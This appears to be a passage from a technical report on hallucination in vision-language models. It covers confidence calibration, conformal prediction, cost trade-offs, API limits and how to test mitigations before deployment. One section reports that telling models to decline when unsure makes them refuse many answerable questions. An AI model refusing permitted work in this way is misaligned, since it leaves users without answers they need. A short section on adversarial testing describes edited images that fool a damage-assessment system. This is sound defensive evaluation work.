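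One version of HALP predicts hallucinations from the vision encoder's output alone, without the question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 across eight models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it did best, it caught 38% of hallucinations, but about four in five of its refusals were unnecessary. Most of the benchmark images were undamaged, so these results show how well the image alone predicts errors. A check that only has to detect blur could do better.

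### Separate confidence for seeing and for reasoning

A model can also learn to give more useful confidence scores. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image, reason about it and then state two scores from 0 to 10, one for what it saw and one for its reasoning. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, the method combines them with the harmonic mean:

overall confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

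If a model gives 0.2 for seeing and 0.9 for reasoning, the combined score is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. A low score for seeing therefore keeps the combined score low even when the score for reasoning is high.

The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward. The reward rises when the answer is right and when overall confidence matches correctness. The confidence in seeing needs its own target, but nobody had labelled whether the model's image descriptions were accurate. The researchers estimate this from two quantities. D is how much the model's word probabilities change when a mask covers 80% of the image, and H is the average entropy of the words in the description:

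visual certainty = ln D − ln H

The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model's uncertainty about its words is low. The score separated correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on 1,500 captions that Gemini 3 Pro judged.

The table shows averages over 13 benchmarks, most of them about mathematics and diagrams. "Best rival" is the strongest of the other methods the researchers tested.

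| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| | Best rival | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.0% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| | Best rival | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.76 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives the original 8-billion-parameter model a calibration error of 0.20, but its scores on the 13 benchmarks average 0.40.

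The best competing method, which trains a single confidence score, also achieves most of the improvement over the original models. Splitting the score in two lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error only from 0.167 to 0.164 by itself. Adding the visual certainty target lowered it to 0.121, and penalising doubtful words in wrong answers more heavily then lowered it to 0.098.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. The original 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. With VL-Calibration it fell from 0.83 to 0.22, compared with a fall from 0.94 to 0.53 for the best competing method. VL-Calibration is a large improvement, but the average does not show how many individual answers would still pass a confidence threshold of 0.9.

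Some confident errors remained. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, the most common cause of confident wrong answers was the model misreading the image or seeing something that wasn't there. The review counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so it does not show how many errors had a confidence near 1. The visual certainty target may contribute to these errors. If a model mistakes a shadow for a handbag, covering the image changes its prediction and the entropy may be low, so training would reward high confidence in the misreading.

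VL-Calibration also requires retraining, which took about 240 hours of computing on an H200 graphics chip for the smaller model. Better calibration does not protect against attackers, who may manipulate the confidence score through the image.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can guarantee how often a set of possible answers contains the right one.

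1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each question, calculate an error score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. Here α is the error rate that the developer will tolerate.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is at or below the limit.

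The set will contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the new question is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 earlier questions and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th lowest score, and the new score has at least a 90% chance of being no higher.

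A system can answer when the set contains one candidate and decline when it contains several. But the guarantee applies to all questions, while selective risk is the error rate on only the questions the system answers. If at most a fraction α of all questions get a wrong single-answer set, selective risk can be as high as α divided by coverage, the share of questions answered. With α = 5% and 40% coverage, that is 12.5%.

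Suppose the 200 answers are all replies to yes-or-no questions, and those questions are used to set the limit. With a guarantee of 85%, the system answers the 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95 and declines the rest. Of these confident answers, 20 are wrong, so the selective risk is 20%, the same as with the gate at 0.9. With a guarantee of 95%, the limit has to allow for right answers to which the model gave a probability of only 0.05. Every set then contains both "yes" and "no", so the system declines every question.

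Poor images can break the exchangeability assumption. If a developer sets the limit on clear photographs and users send blurred ones, the guarantee no longer holds. Including blurred photographs among the earlier questions helps only if they resemble users' photographs in kind and proportion. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across all images and can fail badly for blurred ones.

### Refusal under blur

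The fog tests by Fauzan and Surya showed that whether a model declines to answer when it can't make out the image depends heavily on how the question is worded. Fog is only a rough guide to blur, though, because it lowers the contrast of the whole scene, whereas blur removes fine detail first. A medicine box may still be recognisable by its shape and colour when the dose printed on it is unreadable, so the model may be less likely to treat the image as unclear. For example, the app in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues guessed at unreadable text.

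VL-Calibration offers indirect evidence. Its calibration error was similar, at 0.105, when training used blur instead of masks to estimate visual certainty. But the benchmarks contained ordinary images, so this result does not show whether the trained model lowers its confidence when a user's photograph is blurred.

### Declining too often

Telling a model to be careful can make it refuse questions it would otherwise answer correctly. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models the same questions with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not explicitly visible. They used 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows how often the models declined, first without the instruction and then with it.

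| Model | VQA v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

The paper prints these rates as 0.32, 0.28 and so on under a heading labelled per cent. They must be fractions, because 0.32% of 2,000 questions would be 6.4 questions.

Gupta and Chakraborty count a refusal whenever the model had answered without the instruction, even if that answer was wrong, so some of the refusals may have prevented errors. But many of the refusals on POPE were probably unnecessary. Qwen3-VL-8B declined more than half of the POPE questions, while even LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, answers about 85% of POPE's questions about COCO photographs correctly.

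The researchers conclude that the models still use the image when they refuse. When they corrupted the image, the score of the first word of the reply changed, even in refusals. This shows that the image affects the decision to refuse, but not that the model could read the answer from it. A model that declined because a photograph was unclear would also respond to a change in the photograph. The researchers found stronger evidence when they suppressed the internal activation pattern associated with refusal, which made the models answer again.

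### Taking a second look

A system can also re-examine the image before it declines to answer. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) have Qwen2.5-VL-7B look again at parts of the image that received little attention. The method magnifies these parts up to 2× and asks a specific question about each, such as whether a certain object is visible. It then removes or corrects the original claim, or adds a hedge if the result is unclear. They report that this lowered the hallucination rate by 9.8 percentage points and raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions by 4.7 points.

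Enlarging a region may reveal the house keys on a far shelf, but it can't restore detail that blur has removed from a medicine label. The method also re-examines the image only when an uncertainty score exceeds 0.3. Token entropy makes up 30% of the score, scattered attention 25%, disagreement between sampled answers 25% and hedging words 20%. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. A false claim with no token entropy, no hedging and no disagreement between samples would then score at most 0.25, even if attention were completely scattered, so the method would not re-examine the image.

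## What should be tested before a method is relied on in deployment?

A method that reduces hallucination on a benchmark may not reduce it much on the photographs an app's users send. Zhao and colleagues, who developed SAFE, write that benchmark gains do not justify deploying it in high-stakes settings such as medical diagnosis, and they recommend thorough testing in the relevant field. Such a test should compare the complete system with and without the method, on images like those its users take, and count omissions and delays as well as false statements. Before planning a test, a team has to find out whether it can run the method.

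### Which methods can a team run?

Most decoding-time methods need information that the providers of closed models usually withhold.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| VCD, ICD, M3ID, SAFE, VGS-Decoding | Scores for the candidate tokens in two runs, and control over which token comes next |
| ONLY, CAI, VEGD, ReWEIGH | Control over the next token, and access to attention or internal vectors |
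| HALP, PAS | Internal vectors or attention |
| Gate on token probability or entropy | Token probabilities |
| Gate on stated confidence or repeated answers | The text of the replies |
| Check of image quality | The image |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware has access to all of this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not return token log probabilities or accept a custom temperature. In January 2026, a developer wrote in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that these earlier models returned log probabilities with reasoning switched off, unless the reply had to follow a fixed format.

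Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities and for changes to the scores of individual tokens. The interface also rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models.

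The evidence on Google is weaker. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. A team can check its own model by sending a test request.

These limits rule out contrastive decoding, ReWEIGH, any gate based on token probability, and a greedy baseline on such models. In place of the greedy baseline, the team can ask each question several times and report the average error rate and how often the answer changed. It can still check image quality, offer an option to decline, or ask again about an enlarged part of the photograph, because none of these requires access to the model's scores.

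Anthropic's compatibility interface ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. One of them is the seed, a number that developers set to make random choices repeatable. A test that sets a seed would run normally, but the model's answers could still vary from run to run.

A provider can also change a model after the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded their image understanding. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A team should therefore keep its test photographs, record the model version and date with each result, and repeat the test after every update.

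### Photographs and questions from the intended use

Suppose a team is building an app that reads medicine labels for blind people. It might collect 3,000 photographs in these proportions:

| Photographs | Number | Example | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,500 | The label in daylight | The dose |
| Degraded | 900 | A blurred or dark label | The dose if it is legible, otherwise a request for a better photograph |
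| Ambiguous | 300 | A thumb may be hiding another digit after the "5" | A description of what is visible and what may be hidden |
| Missing evidence | 300 | The back of the box, or a failed upload | A statement that the dose is not in the picture |

Each photograph needs two labels. One gives the true dose, copied from the box itself, and the other records whether a person can read the dose in the photograph. Without the second label, a lucky guess from an unreadable photograph would count as a success.

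Photographs taken by blind users are better test images than clear photographs with blur added by software, because they contain the faults that occur in practice, often several at once. Artificial damage is still useful for finding the point at which a model fails, if it is severe enough. In Fauzan and Surya's study, for example, the models did not lose much accuracy even at the heaviest standard fog grade.

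Test questions should use the app's exact wording. Erol took 100 caption photographs that two models had described correctly and asked the models whether it was true that the thing they had named was not shown. SmolVLM2-500M wrongly answered "yes" every time, and the compressed Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14 times. Part of the gap may come from the smaller model's difficulty with complex instructions. Even so, a factory that plans to ask "Is it true that the safety guard is not fitted?" cannot rely on a good score for "Is there a safety guard?".

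### What to compare and count

The baseline should be the same model with greedy decoding and the same prompt and length limit, because the audits showed that much of a method's apparent gain can come from switching away from sampling. For a contrastive method, a second control should remove unlikely tokens as the method does but leave out the contrast. The team should tune the method's settings on separate photographs, since tuning on the test photographs would make the method look better than it is.

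The team should count errors above the confidence threshold separately. Suppose greedy decoding makes 100 errors in the test, 40 of them with confidence above 0.9, and a new method makes 60 errors, 40 of them above 0.9. The method makes 40% fewer errors, but an app that accepts only answers above 0.9 would still show users 40 errors, because it would already have rejected the ones the method removed.

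Some methods also raise or lower the confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.9 may be stricter for one version of the model than for the other. A fairer comparison is to set each version's threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, and then count the errors among those answers.

A confidence threshold chosen for one task may not suit another. On image descriptions, SmolVLM2-500M's confidence was mostly between 0.37 and 0.63, although Erol counted 92% of the descriptions as correct. That count was lenient, because a description had to share only one content word with the reference. Even so, a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected most of the good descriptions too.

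To count omissions, the team can list the facts a person could read in each photograph, such as the medicine's name, strength and expiry date, and mark each one as right, wrong or absent in the reply. Zhao and colleagues warn that SAFE's caution may suppress useful details, which can itself harm people who depend on the descriptions.

### Other abilities, delay and memory

A change in decoding can worsen performance on tasks that have nothing to do with hallucinated objects. In an example from Fazli and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT with VCD gave a length in a geometry figure as 15, a number printed in the figure, when the right answer was 12. They suggest that VCD may have amplified the printed number because that number depended on the image.

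An overall score can hide such damage. In the same study, AGLA changed LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on MMStar only from 32.8% to 31.3%, but accuracy on mathematics rose from 19.6% to 26.0% and accuracy on science and technology fell from 25.2% to 14.8%. The model was already close to guessing (25%) on science and technology without AGLA, and a loss of knowledge alone would have left it there. The lower score may mean that AGLA changed the format of the answers or made the model favour certain letters. A better test of side effects uses tasks that the model does well without the method, starting with the app's other functions.

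Delay matters too. Zhao and colleagues timed several methods on a set of open questions about images, with replies of up to 256 tokens.

| Method | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 11.2 s | 26.2 s |
| VCD | 24.4 s | 54.1 s |
| Beam search | 33.9 s | 77.2 s |
| OPERA | 41.4 s | 90.0 s |
| SAFE | 77.6 s | 131.8 s |

SAFE took about seven times as long as sampling and 2.3 times as long as beam search. The comparison is rough because dividing the published total times by the average times gives 60 replies for most methods but only 31 for SAFE. The longest response times matter to users as much as the average, since someone waiting at a pharmacy counter may give up on a slow answer. The team should measure average and longest response times on its own hardware, with as many simultaneous requests as it expects.

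Available memory may limit which version of a model a team can use. In Erol's experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about 16 gibibytes in its 16-bit form and 4.5 in its 4-bit form. If the team tests the 16-bit version but deploys the 4-bit one, its test results are for a different model. Contrastive methods also need extra memory for the second run's intermediate results, so the team should measure peak memory with the largest images and longest replies it will allow.

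### How many trials does a rare error need?

A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If each trial has an independent probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 3,000, it could still be 0.1%, and an app that handles 10,000 images a day could make an average of up to ten errors a day. Ruling out an average of more than one error a day would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

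Each failure during the test raises the limit. The next table applies to 3,000 trials.

| Failures in the test | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Errors a day in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 26 |

Small tests give much wider ranges. In Erol's blur experiment, each of the two main models failed on three of 100 photographs. Erol repeatedly resampled the 100 results and got a range of 0% to 7% for the error rate. The true rate can't be 0%, because each model did fail. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.6% to 8.5%.

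These calculations assume independent trials. If the 3,000 photographs show 300 medicine boxes ten times each, and the model reads each box either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, the test has only 300 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is then 1% instead of 0.1%.

The limit a test can place on the error rate for one kind of photograph depends on how many photographs of that kind it includes. In the label test, finding no errors on the 300 ambiguous photographs would still be consistent with an error rate of 1% on such photographs, regardless of the results on the other 2,700.

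The overall error rate also has to reflect how often each kind of image occurs in use. Suppose a model fails on 4% of dark photographs and 0.2% of clear ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 2.1%, but if a tenth of users' photographs are dark and the rest are clear, the rate in use would be 0.58%.

Two methods should be compared on the same photographs, because only the photographs that one method gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is more accurate. Suppose a new method corrects 20 of the old method's errors on 500 photographs but introduces 12 new ones. It makes eight fewer errors overall, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five.

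### When the costs reverse the choice

A method that makes fewer false statements can be the worse choice if it leaves out too much. Fazli and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 show this for CEI, which alters the model's internal state. Compared with greedy decoding, it lowered recall from 79.6% to 68.6% and the share of mentioned objects that were false from 14.8% to 9.5%. For every 100 real objects, the number of false ones with greedy decoding is therefore about

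79.6 × 0.148 / (1 − 0.148) = 13.8

The same calculation for CEI gives 7.2. Both numbers are approximate because CHAIR can count repeated mentions of a false object. The next table gives a weighted total of the errors under three assumptions about how serious each kind of error is.

| | Greedy decoding | CEI |
|---|---|---|
| False objects per 100 real ones | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Real objects missed | 20.4 | 31.4 |
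| Total cost if both cost 1 | 34 | 39 |
| Total cost if a false object costs 5 and a miss costs 1 | 90 | 67 |
| Total cost if a false object costs 1 and a miss costs 5 | 116 | 164 |

CEI is the better choice only if naming an object that isn't there does at least 1.7 times as much harm as missing one that is. That may be true for a shop's product descriptions, where an invented accessory leads to returned goods, but it is unlikely for a blind person who wants to know what is lying on the stairs.

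Passing a question to a person also costs money. In an invented example, an insurer compares two systems for finding cracked headlights in 1,000 photographs, and a wrong decision costs €10 on average.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of a crack | 20 | 5 |
| Missed cracks | 30 | 15 |
| Photographs passed to a person | 50 | 300 |
| Total cost if each check costs €1 | €550 | €500 |
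| Total cost if each check costs €2 | €600 | €800 |

System B avoids 30 errors but needs 250 more checks, so it is cheaper only if a check costs less than €1.20. The insurer may also have too few staff for 300 checks. A team should set these costs before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose figures that favour its preferred system.

### A trial under attack

An error rate measured on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how a model will perform on images chosen to fool it. If people could gain from the model's errors, the method should be tested separately on such images.

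For the insurer, testers could take 300 photographs of intact headlights and try to make the system report a crack in each. They should use whatever a dishonest customer could, including edited pixels and misleading text placed on the car, and send the files through the same compression and resizing as real uploads. If the system uses an open model, they should assume the attacker has a copy and knows the decoding method.

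Testers should run the same attacks with and without the decoding method, since a method that amplifies the image may also amplify planted evidence. They should then design new attacks against the model with the method applied, because images made to fool the original model may understate what an attacker could achieve. The results should include the number of false cracks reported, the confidence of each report and how many attempts the attacks took. An app for people photographing their own kitchens can skip most of this testing, because its users have nothing to gain from such an error.

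### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must withstand errors and faults, in itself or its surroundings, as far as possible, and must have appropriate protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A provider that knows its system fails on blurred photographs would probably have to disclose this. Article 15 doesn't mention image quality or the model's confidence, and it sets no numerical limit on errors.

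These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same date for stand-alone systems in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

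National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and machinery among the products. An app that describes household photographs may be in neither group, even though misreading a dose could be dangerous. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards. Providers who follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may matter more to a test plan than the general wording of Article 15.

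The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document where its results may not generalise, and check that it can fail safely outside the limits of its knowledge. The framework's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "confabulation", or confidently stated but false content, as a risk. This includes confident errors about images, but the supplement does not prescribe a test with poor photographs.

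Medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten principles for machine learning in 2021. The regulators ask developers to test a device under clinically relevant conditions, consider how well the person and the model perform together, and monitor the model once it is in use. For a system that reads skin photographs, clinically relevant conditions would presumably include the dim and blurred pictures that patients send. The principles leave the developer and the regulator to choose the test images and set the acceptable error rate, though rules for a particular kind of device may be more specific.
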